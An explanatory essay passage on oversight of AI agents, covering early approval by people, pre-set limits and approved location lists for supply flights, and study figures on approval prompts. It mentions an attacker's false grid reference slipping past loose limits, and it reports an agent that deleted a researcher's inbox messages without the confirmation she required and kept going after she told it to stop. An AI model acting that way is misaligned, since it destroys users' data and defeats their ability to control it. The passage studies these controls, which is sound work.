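Approvers can sometimes do the slow part of the check early. If the order for the 06:00 flight arrives the evening before, the approver can enter the four values then, and software can check the agent's command against them almost instantly in the morning. The approver also can't be influenced by the agent's proposal, because it doesn't exist yet. This won't help in an emergency where the right location becomes known only minutes before the flight.

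When the right values aren't known in time, limits set in advance are more practical. A commander could allow flights of up to 500 kg to positions on an approved list and forbid all others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that practitioners already set constraints before an agent starts, but warns that what an agent may technically do differs from what the user intended. A limit that allowed flights anywhere in the battalion's area would have let the false grid reference through, whereas the approved list would have stopped it unless the attacker's location was on the list.

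Software has to enforce these limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Limits also save little work if they send most decisions back to a person. Most of the rules in Yan's experiment said "ask". People who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time they spent setting the rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A commander who wants limits to work under time pressure has to decide beforehand which flights to allow without asking and which to forbid.
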